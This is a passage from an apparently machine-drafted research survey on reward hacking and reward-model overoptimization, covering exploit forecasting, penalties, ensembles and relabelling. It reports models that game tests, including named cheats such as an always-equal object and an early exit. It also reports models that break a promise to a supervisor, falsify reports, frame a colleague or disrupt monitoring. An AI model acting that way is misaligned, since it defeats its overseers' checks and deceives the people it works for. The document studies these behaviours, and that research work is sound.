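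Forecasting at higher pressure is therefore harder than one would expect from the 12 out of 12 result. Someone may find one exploit after moderate training and conclude that it is the judge's main flaw, but further training may produce a different exploit that ranked as harmless in the original audit. A fitted curve has the same weakness because it describes only the harm from the exploit that dominated during the measurements. Repeating the audit on intermediate checkpoints would probably catch some of these changes in the dominant exploit, but Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

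### Predicting onset for a new training recipe

A developer can also ask when a known exploit will become dominant, and whether a different training recipe would delay it. To study this, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained Qwen3 models on programming problems whose tests had a loophole that let a program earn full reward without solving the problem. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled programs exploited the loophole.

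Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks three probabilities for each problem instead of modeling the network. These are the probabilities that the policy writes a correct solution, an exploit or something else. The initial values come from sampling the starting policy. At each simulated step, the program draws random outcomes for the problems that the recipe schedules and compares rewards within each problem, as GRPO does. It then adjusts the probabilities for every problem, using coefficients that capture how reinforcing an exploit on one problem makes exploits more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fitted these coefficients to a few real training runs. Repeating the simulation gives a distribution of onset steps.

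The simulator was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model under one training recipe. It then predicted results for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes that differed in problem order, learning rate and number of samples per problem.

| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

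The simulator could predict a recipe's median onset better than five actual runs could, because onset varies a lot between runs of the same recipe and the median of five is noisy. The simulator can generate 100 runs with very little compute. For the 20th percentile of onset, which matters more to a cautious developer, the two methods were about equally good.

For one of the eight recipes, which had a lower learning rate, both methods show an error of exactly zero. Deng and colleagues count a run that never reaches onset as reaching it on the last step, so probably no run of this recipe reached onset. Without this recipe, the average errors work out to 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs. The simulator's advantage remains, although a rank correlation over eight recipes is not very precise.

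Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose among problem orders they had designed to delay exploitation. Onset came 96.6% later, on average, with the four chosen orders than with four standard ones. They report no real runs of the rejected orders, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from choosing with the simulator and how much from the designs themselves.

### Reconciling the two results

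Deng and colleagues found that the initial rate of exploitation does not determine when onset occurs. One starting policy exploited the loophole more often than another before training but took much longer to reach onset. This seems to contradict the timing formula of Lyu and colleagues, in which the time to onset is roughly inversely proportional to initial exposure.

Lyu and colleagues ranked patterns within a run, where every pattern faces the same learning rate, problems and number of samples, and their timing formula comes from a single recipe. Deng and colleagues instead compared runs in which those conditions, or the policy itself, differed. Even in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, switching to easy problems alone stopped patterns with high exposure from spreading. Exposure can therefore help rank the known flaws in a planned run, but an initial rate alone can't determine which of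 two planned runs will reach onset first.

A second loophole in the SimHack experiments is harder to fit into the exposure account. A program could earn full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the problem. At first, most programs that did so were ordinary faulty attempts and far fewer hard-coded the expected outputs, but hard-coding came to dominate. The likely reason is that hard-coding works on any problem, whereas reinforcing a faulty algorithm specific to one problem teaches the policy little that it can reuse. The patterns that Lyu and colleagues planted were all reusable across problems, so their experiment couldn't reveal this difference.

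How a feature relates to good work also affects when a policy starts to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents CHERRL, an environment that adds a known bias to a language-model judge. Every output with a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular choice of words, gets the same bonus. A 4-billion-parameter policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The bonus was the same in every setting, so it can't explain the difference in timing.

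The feature's association with good answers in the first 60 steps better explains when exploitation began. Blessings in medical answers were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and exploitation began at step 68. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, and exploitation took more than 450 steps to begin in both settings. Across the six settings, the rank correlation between this association and onset is −0.83 (by arithmetic). Training reinforces features that accompany good answers even before the policy benefits from the bias itself. The common reward-model biases toward length and confidence fit this pattern.

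After onset, the speed of exploitation depended on a different factor, probably how reliably the policy could produce the feature. A bias toward a rigid format spread slowly, and the policy produced that format only 66% of the time even when asked for it, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Lyu and colleagues also cite CATCH, an environment whose program tests contain deliberate loopholes. According to their summary, both the initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward affect when hacking emerges.

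### Exploits too rare to sample

Measuring exposure requires the pattern to appear in a sample. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 responses from each starting policy on each set of problems. A pattern that appears in none of them could still earn up to 0.19 rewards per step (at 95% confidence). That is at most 57 rewards over 300 steps, too few for onset in their experiments, but up to 570 over 3,000 steps, well within the range where onset occurred.

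In 2026, EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried to estimate such low exploit rates before the exploits appeared. It used coding problems with vulnerable tests and identified exploits with a second, secure set of tests. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters, on examples of exploits instead of training it with reinforcement learning, then tested it on other kinds of exploit.

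The method is importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for having done so. EleutherAI trained a copy of the model to exploit the tests and took the opening words of the copy's reasoning. The original model continued from these openings, and each successful exploit counted with the weight

(probability of the opening under the original model) / (probability under the copy).

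If an opening is 100,000 times less likely under the original model than under the copy, an exploit that follows from it counts as 1/100,000 of an exploit. With enough samples, the average is correct, but only if the copy produces the openings that lead the original model to exploits.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
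| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

EleutherAI's early estimates were up to five orders of magnitude too low. They became roughly right only once exploits were common enough to count directly, and even then they were noisy, as the impossible estimate of 110% shows. The early estimates were too low because they covered deliberate exploits, while most of the real ones arose another way. The copy's openings contained a plan to exploit from the start, but most early exploits by the original model looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning in 35 of the 56 exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass".

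The trend in the estimates was much more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would eventually exceed 10% of outputs. The slope perfectly separated the six that did from ten that did not.

EleutherAI gives good reasons to doubt this result. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data and only two from the model trained on exploits, so the test mostly distinguished models that were learning to exploit from models that weren't. The training and test exploits were also similar in style, which probably made the trend clearer than it would be in practice. And a developer needs to distinguish outcomes within a single reinforcement-learning run, where an exploit that nobody is monitoring could emerge. EleutherAI concludes that the method can't be used to certify a run as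 safe.

The trend may also differ between model families. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, after fine-tuning on some exploits, GPT-OSS models generalized to other exploits much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

### Early signs inside the model

Training may change how a model assesses exploits before the model starts to use them often. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for such changes in a 14-billion-parameter coding model trained against program tests with three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they gave the model the same flawed solutions, all of which passed the tests. They asked it whether each solution solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what would explain the difference. Their score is the share of solutions for which the model's answers showed that it clearly understood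 all three points.

The score passed 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before exploits consistently made up a quarter of the model's outputs. Combining the score with the current exploit rate also gave a better forecast than the rate alone. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of outputs were exploits, the exploit rate 20 steps later averaged 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high.

Beigi and colleagues found related signals in the model's internal activations a few steps earlier still. However, they located these signals using a checkpoint from step 200, after exploitation had become common. To use them, a developer would need either a model that had already learned to exploit the tests or evidence that the signals carry over from another model. The 40-step lead also depends on a threshold they chose for description, although they report the same ordering at nearby values.

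They also created takeovers on purpose by copying the model at step 180 and blocking two of the three loopholes. Within 60 steps, the remaining loophole accounted for 85–91% of exploits. The model had become better at explaining that loophole 12 to 17 steps before it began using it more, so in this case there was some warning of the takeover.

In another branch, the researchers switched the reward to the complete tests. Exploits fell from 40% of outputs to 3%, but the score hardly changed. When they restored the flawed tests 80 steps later, exploits exceeded a quarter of outputs again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Low exploitation under a good reward was therefore weak evidence about what the same model would do under a flawed one.

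*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) finds that signs of an exploit often appear in a model's activations before they appear in its final output, in patterns that differ from model to model. Monitoring these signs could help stop a bad response as the model generates it, but it doesn't forecast what further training will do.

### What the forecasts take as given

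All these methods start from exploits that the researchers already know. Lyu and colleagues audited 14 patterns, Deng and colleagues simulated loopholes they had defined, and both EleutherAI and Beigi and colleagues used tests designed with particular flaws. If every exploit on the list has low exposure, a developer learns only that none of them is likely to become common soon. Answer C in Gans's example would be on such a list only if someone had already noticed that the proxy overrates it.

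The main results come from policies of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Lyu and colleagues expect that larger policies may find patterns outside their list. Newer judges may also lack the known loopholes but have others. Qwen3.8-27B, which Lyu and colleagues audited but did not train against, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. An audit with the same list would therefore find almost no errors in it, even if it made other kinds.

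The flaws or the habits of exploiting them were also mostly artificial. Lyu and colleagues used real flaws in real judges but planted the patterns in the policy, CHERRL's bias came from a bonus its designers added, and EleutherAI's problems included hints about the exploit. These choices made the experiments possible but also made exploits easier to find and count than in ordinary training.

These papers also haven't tested exposure on a trained reward model, the kind of proxy used in the 2022 experiment. Such a model gives a graded score instead of accepting or rejecting an answer, so it has no false-positive rate. The natural substitute is how far a pattern's score exceeds the average for the same prompt, multiplied by how often the policy produces the pattern. A developer could measure this for length, hedging or agreement with the user. But these features vary by degree and often accompany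 real quality, so deciding which outputs count as exploits would be much harder.

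## What penalties, ensembles and fresh labels do to hidden errors

A developer who can't list a proxy's errors in advance can still try to limit the damage they do. Penalties and weaker selection leave the errors in the proxy but keep the policy from reaching them. Ensembles cancel only some of the errors. Fresh labels can remove an error, but usually only after the policy has begun to exploit it. These remedies also differ in how many trusted scores they need, and such scores are scarce, since a developer with plenty of them would hardly need a proxy.

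### Choosing how strongly to select

The simplest remedy is to stop optimizing before true reward falls. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the stopping point for best-of-n. It takes outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score, converts the proxy scores to ranks between 0 and 1, and numerically solves their equation for the peak.

HedgeTune also tunes two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the output's proxy score and T is a temperature. It approaches ordinary best-of-n when T is low and ignores the scores almost entirely when T is high. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of outputs, one plus a Poisson variable, and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the proxy scores are evenly spread, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same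 average proxy reward. A developer can therefore use it to approximate penalized reinforcement learning at many penalty weights without training a policy for each.

Khalaf and colleagues tested all three rules on small proxies trained with labels from a larger reward model. When true reward rose and then fell as selection strengthened, they could tune the rules to reach the peak, but when the proxy conflicted with true reward throughout, the best setting was no selection.

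The calibration needs true scores, which Khalaf and colleagues suggest taking from a language-model judge or a reward model too expensive for routine use. The scores must also cover outputs near the top of the proxy's ranking. Khalaf and colleagues had 12,600 outputs for each prompt, of which only about 13 fall in the top thousandth, where most best-of-1,000 selections come from. A single setting for all prompts can also be too strong for some and too weak for others.

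Stopping training early does not correct the reward model's error. The KL penalty in the 2022 experiment raised gold reward no more than stopping early would have.

### Why a chi-squared penalty is stricter on rare outputs

A different penalty can do more. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1).

KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, while χ² averages the ratio itself, minus one. An output that has become 1,000 times likelier contributes 6.9 to the first average and 999 to the second. The difference is largest for policies like those in the heavy-tail theorem, which earn a high proxy reward from very rare outputs. For the three policies used to illustrate that theorem, the figures are (by arithmetic):

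| Starting probability of the exploit | New probability | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10 million |

The KL penalty nearly vanishes as the exploit gets rarer and more extreme, and the χ² penalty grows.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a χ² penalty puts a floor under true reward. The idea of the proof is short. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and let r be their correlation there. The proxy P then splits into two parts,

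P = r·T + √(1 − r²)·W,

where T is true reward and W is everything else, with variance 1 and no correlation with T under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of W by at most √χ². Rearranging gives

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

A developer who knows r can maximize the right-hand side without further observations of the true reward. If the result is above zero, true reward has improved. KL divergence gives no such lower bound, because a remainder with variance 1 can still have a heavy tail.

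In Gans's example with three answers, r is 0.88. Maximizing the right-hand side gives a policy that chooses answer A about 95% of the time and answer C about 5% (by arithmetic). The floor guarantees an expected true value of 0.83, and the actual value is 0.87. A KL penalty achieves at most 0.86 at any weight, so the advantage is small here, where C isn't very rare. Neither penalty corrects C's score, and as the weight approaches zero, both lead the policy to choose C.

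The method needs trusted scores to estimate the correlation r, but only for ordinary outputs. This is much easier than locating a peak, but it can also miss rare errors. Suppose the proxy equals true reward, which has a standard deviation of 1, except that one output in 100,000 gets a bonus of 10 points. The right penalty weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues give as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), is about 0.03. A sample of 1,000 outputs has a 99% chance of containing no bonus, in which case the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and the recommended penalty is zero.

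In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, the starting policy had a gold reward of 16.37, and optimizing without a penalty cut this to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94. These are medians of five runs. The KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the two penalties are hard to tell apart on reward, though the χ² runs varied less. The researchers chose the best weight for each penalty by its gold reward, which a developer couldn't do.

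The choice of what to penalize made a larger difference. RLHF usually penalizes changes in the policy's individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalized changes in its occupancy measure, the distribution of situations and actions that the policy produces over time. In a simulation of insulin dosing, where the proxy includes the cost of insulin, slightly lowering each dose changes each action only a little, but the effects add up to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Policies trained with penalties on actions had a true reward of about −74,000, no better than the base policy's −73,000. The χ² penalty on occupancy raised it to −48,000, close to the −43,000 of a policy trained on the true reward. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

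### Pessimistic best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the χ² penalty without training a policy. They start from coverage, a measure of how well the starting policy already covers the outputs of some better policy. Coverage C is the average, over the better policy's outputs, of how many times likelier each one is than under the starting policy. If the better policy gives only good answers, and these make up a tenth of what the starting policy writes, then C is 10. (A high C therefore means poor coverage.)

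Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error on ordinary outputs, with all rewards between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most

C/n + √(n · ε²).

As the number of draws n increases, the first term shrinks because a good answer is more likely to appear, while the second grows because an error in the proxy is more likely to determine which answer is selected. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms balance at n = 100, where each is 0.1. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about √(C · ε²), or 0.03 here, and that best-of-n can't always reach that limit, even with the best choice of n.

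Their alternative can reach it. It samples from the policy

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − ν)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and ν makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method draws n outputs, uses their scores to estimate ν, and then accepts or rejects outputs at random in proportion to their weights. The weight grows in a straight line with the score, so no output can become more than about 1/β times likelier. At β = 0.05 that is a factor of 20. A KL penalty with the same weight allows factors of up to e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

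Drawing more samples then makes the output distribution match the formula more closely without increasing optimization pressure. The guarantee holds for any large n, although quality that starts above the guaranteed level can still fall toward it. The ideal β depends on C and ε, which developers usually don't know.

On GSM8K, with the language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples per problem, ordinary best-of-n with a weak reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting policy. The pessimistic version avoided this loss, but its 0.9% gain was within the margin of error. With the largest reward model tested, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic version by 12.4%. Even with the best β for each case, many of the differences were not significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the answers were simply right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts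 that best-of-n with a well-chosen n does nearly as well as the pessimistic version.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this approach is too conservative because it holds back every unusual output, including good ones. They instead lower the scores of individual outputs. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers, then use the network's prediction error on a new answer as the penalty. Training the network requires prompts and the policy's own answers, but no labels.

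They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OpenAssistant reward model, and trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512, both in percent.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
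| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. The paper's text describes the improvement with n as monotonic, but its table shows a fall of 1.5 points from the peak. On the two harder tests, it was best to ignore the reward model and choose the most familiar-looking answer, but a developer without an answer key would not have known that. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. Comparing weights this way also requires an answer key.

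The penalty detects unfamiliar answers, which aren't always wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the penalty reacted to the solution's failure to follow the required format. A wrong answer in the right format could pass. The method should therefore work best on rare errors like answer C. It does little against a bias toward confident answers, since the starting policy writes those all the time and the predictor has learned their patterns.

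### Ensembles and the errors their members share

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and lowering the mean when the models disagree. With 25% label noise, best-of-n still overoptimized the mean, but true reward did not decline under the other two rules at up to 12,500 samples per prompt, or 8.4 nats of KL divergence. Under PPO, both rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it.

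Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They found that optimizing against one reward model often fails to raise the score from another trained on the same data, which means that many errors are specific to one model. Ensembles help with those errors. Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single model. But some exploits survived in every ensemble because all the members made similar mistakes.

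A simple decomposition explains why. Write the score from member j as

true reward + b(y) + e_j(y),

where b is an error that all members share and e_j is the member's own. Averaging over more members shrinks the second error and leaves the first untouched. Disagreement between members depends only on e_j, because b is the same for all of them and cancels out. Taking the lowest score doesn't help either, since every score includes b.

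The next table applies this to answers A and C with invented scores from three members.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Lowest score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| C, if only member 1 overrates it | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| C, if all three overrate it | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

When one member of the ensemble is wrong, the others disagree with it, and using the lowest score favors A. When all three are wrong, C wins under any of the rules, and the members' scores for C are even closer together than their scores for A. Shared errors are likely when the members were trained on the same labels or built from the same pretrained network. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues examined scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged one, so an ensemble of those five would have done the same, with no disagreement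 among its members about which answer was better.

The two 2023 papers are compatible, because an ensemble can stop average gold reward from falling while particular exploits remain, and PPO optimizes more strongly than best-of-n toward the remaining errors.

Later work has mostly reduced the computation ensembles need or made their members more varied. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches three output layers to one network and reports about the same gold reward as with three separate models. This takes much less computation, but an error in the shared network affects all three scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other variants, including averaging the parameters of several reward models and routing each prompt to specialized parts of one network. More varied members share fewer errors, but they still share any that come from the labels.

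Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, discounts reward where an ensemble of value estimates disagrees and, as a second warning signal, where human annotators disagree with one another. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on small grid worlds and simulated robots, with synthetic annotators. Singha explicitly assumes that the proxy's error is no larger than an increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement. This assumption fails when models and annotators all make the same mistake, because the error can be large even though disagreement is close to zero.

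### Fresh labels

All these methods use the labels a developer already has. The developer can instead collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs, train a new reward model on them, and continue optimizing. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning law to predict how much this helps.

Suppose the policy travels a total distance d (the square root of KL) in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. A single round covers d/k and, by the law, gains

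(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)).

Adding up k such rounds gives

d · (α − β log d + β log k),

which exceeds the result of a single round by βd log k. The loss term in the law grows with the distance traveled under one reward model, and each new model sets that distance back to zero.

With the values invented earlier, α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, one round of 16 nats gives a gold reward of 1.01. Splitting the same distance into two rounds gives 1.71, and splitting it into four gives 2.40. Under the formula, k rounds make the peak k times as far away and k times as high, so two rounds would double the highest achievable gold reward.

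The predicted gain cannot continue indefinitely, because at around 100 rounds the formula would exceed the ceiling of σ√(2K) that Aouad and colleagues derived for normally distributed gold scores. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for very short rounds, but did not know how short. They also assumed that distances add up from round to round and that α and β stay the same. They point out that repeated rounds leave the α term unchanged, and with it the errors that act like random noise, but they inferred this from the assumption of a constant α and did not measure it. A developer who pooled the labels from all rounds would train on more data each time, which could well change both coefficients.

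*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* simulated the process with a gold reward model supplying the labels. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained. The formula predicts slower gains in later rounds but no leveling off. The most robust strategy was to restart from the starting policy in every round, though this sacrificed some flexibility in optimization. Restarting doesn't fit the formula because the distances no longer accumulate across rounds. Any improvement has to come from a better reward model.

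New labels work because optimization makes a hidden error common. In Gans's example, 100 comparisons of the starting policy's answers would include about four that involve C. The same number drawn from best-of-64 would include about 40 between A and C. Even if C had a starting probability of one in 100,000, about half of the comparisons drawn from best-of-60,000 would compare it with another answer, so a modest number of labels can correct a mistake that the original dataset was very unlikely to reveal.

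But fresh labels can correct a mistake only after the policy has made it. Labels on its current outputs don't reveal flaws that will appear only under the next reward model. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a new exploit soon replaced a blocked one, so a developer who relabels every few hundred steps would be correcting errors well after the policy had learned to use them.

The labeler also has to recognize the mistake. People sometimes approve wrong answers more often after optimization than before, as evaluators did in Wen and colleagues' study. If labelers choose C over A more than half the time, each new batch of comparisons raises C's score further, and the error is larger in the new reward model than in the old one.

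## What the curves say about the values of AI systems

Reward-model overoptimization looks like a small, measurable version of the larger worry that an AI system's values could look right while the system is weak and turn out to be wrong once it can do more. Inferring from the curves that this could happen requires four premises.

1. A learned standard can match people's intended preferences on familiar outcomes and diverge from them on unfamiliar ones.
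2. Stronger optimization reaches more of the unfamiliar outcomes.
3. Ordinary testing need not reveal the divergence beforehand.
4. An AI system's own values stand to the values people intended as a reward model stands to gold reward.

The experiments with gold models, human labelers and answer keys support the first two premises, but not universally, because some proxies never led to a decline. There is strong evidence for the premise about testing, which is only that tests can miss the error. For example, RewardBench's mathematics test predicted almost none of the later loss, although better-designed tests predicted much more.

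None of the curves bears directly on the fourth premise. In those experiments, the score is outside the policy, and the experimenter decides how hard to optimize against it. The analogy holds only if the policy has learned something that works like a score, chooses its actions by it, and searches harder for high-scoring actions as it becomes more capable.

In Gans's example with three answers, best-of-4 selects answer A about 86% of the time and the bad answer C about 8%. Suppose a developer trains a new policy to reproduce those choices. The policy might learn only to give the three answers in those proportions, or it might learn the proxy score and pick the best of four candidates by that score. Both policies would give the same answers until someone allowed them more thinking time. The first would then stay the same, while the second, with time to compare 64 candidates, would choose C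 73% of the time.

### Gold reward and human values

A skeptic can say that the 2022 curves show only two related networks disagreeing about odd outputs, which is no evidence about human values.

Overoptimization has also lowered scores from human judges and answer keys, but the curves don't measure how far a system's values would diverge from human ones. In replies to readers, leogao distinguished three sources of error in RLHF: the reward model is less valid on new kinds of output, it fits its data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what people intend. The 2022 design leaves out the third, so the fitted α and β can't be used to estimate that divergence.

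### Whether a policy pursues its reward

A different objection is to the fourth premise. A reward model's score is external to the policy trained on it, and the policy need not care about that score. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behavior. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's computations at that moment concern trash, so the button strengthens its habits of recognizing trash and picking it up. Even if the robot later works out that the button changes its habits, it has no motive to seize the button, because plans about the button were never reinforced. A robot that wants the trash put away would even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it could give the robot other aims.

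Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness as such.

In 2023, Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly instead of having it plan with a learned model of its environment. The limit matters because an agent that learns to predict reward and plans to obtain it does pursue reward. The online forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target in a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

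Turner's argument rules out a simple reading of the curves, in which a trained policy seeks whatever its reward model overrates, but it doesn't refute another version of the fourth premise. Turner expects agents to pursue "some aspect of a historical correlate of reward", and such a correlate is also a learned standard that can match people's intentions in training and diverge from them later, as it did for the agent that learned to reach red objects. That agent's errors differ from the reward model's, so a developer could audit the reward model perfectly and still miss them.

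Language models, unlike the robot, have also read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore reason about how to please a grader early in training, and that reasoning can be reinforced. Turner did not analyze pretrained models in 2022, and has since come to think that this early reasoning makes reward-seeking more likely.

### Testing whose preferences a model follows

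A grader is the process that scores a model's outputs. Wherever the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model that pursues the intended goal and one that pursues the grader's approval behave identically. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues distinguished between the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

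Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite. The other set swapped the two preferences. The documents included users' preferences because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that users want it too. They didn't describe how AI models responded, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and measured how closely their choices followed the grader's preference.

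The method was tested on three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most tests. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four evaluations.

They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. Their choices changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

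One task tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool. The model then had to either keep the promise or break it to complete the assignment. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds (by arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
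| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. Before fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after fine-tuning on documents that said the grader rewarded task completion. Documents that said the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly honest, even though they also said the leadership wanted the task done. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports, had a similar result.

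This is the most direct evidence for the fourth premise. The late checkpoint's standard was what the grader would accept, which matched its developers' wishes only where the grader did. But the evidence comes from a single training run, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding evaluations. The models also recalled the invented documents poorly in some settings. Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Turner defines a reward optimizer by the choice to take reward without completing the task, and the promise task doesn't offer that choice.

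Training a model to cheat made it follow the grader more. For one coding style, ordinary GPT-OSS-120B shifted an average of 33 percentage points in the grader's favor, while a version that another group had trained to exploit tests shifted 86. The figures for Kimi K2.5 were 2 and 15, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

### From exploited tests to other misbehavior

Wang and colleagues read the recent evidence as showing that reward hacking generalizes well beyond tasks with the scoring flaws a policy learned to exploit. If the policy had learned only to exploit those flaws, the damage would stay with those tasks. An important part of the evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic.

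"Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" describes experiments in which models learned about several ways to cheat on programming tests, either from training documents or from their prompts. The models were then trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments, where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to passing tests. Training on the documents alone had not increased this misbehavior, which suggests that the reinforcement learning caused it.

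Outsiders cannot access those environments or Claude's parameters, so the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models and published a partial replication in March 2026. It used Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The programming problems allowed three cheats: an object that counts as equal to anything, an early exit that registers as success, and a file that interferes with the test system.

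In one setting, the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat for most strengths of the KL penalty. In the other setting, the institute first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the cheats and didn't mention the cheats in the prompt. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Wider misbehavior was much less consistent. The institute averaged misalignment rates over six evaluations, including one in which the model could frame a colleague and another in which it could disrupt a monitoring system. The table gives the results for the Olmo models trained on documents, with two runs each. The last column is calculated from the others.

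| Run | Average over six evaluations | Framing a colleague | Average over the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

A single evaluation accounts for much of each average, and for about five sixths of the highest one. As a control, the institute ran the same training with the cheats disabled. The 32B model misbehaved significantly more than its control. The comparison is less clear for the 7B model, whose control also drifted toward misbehavior.

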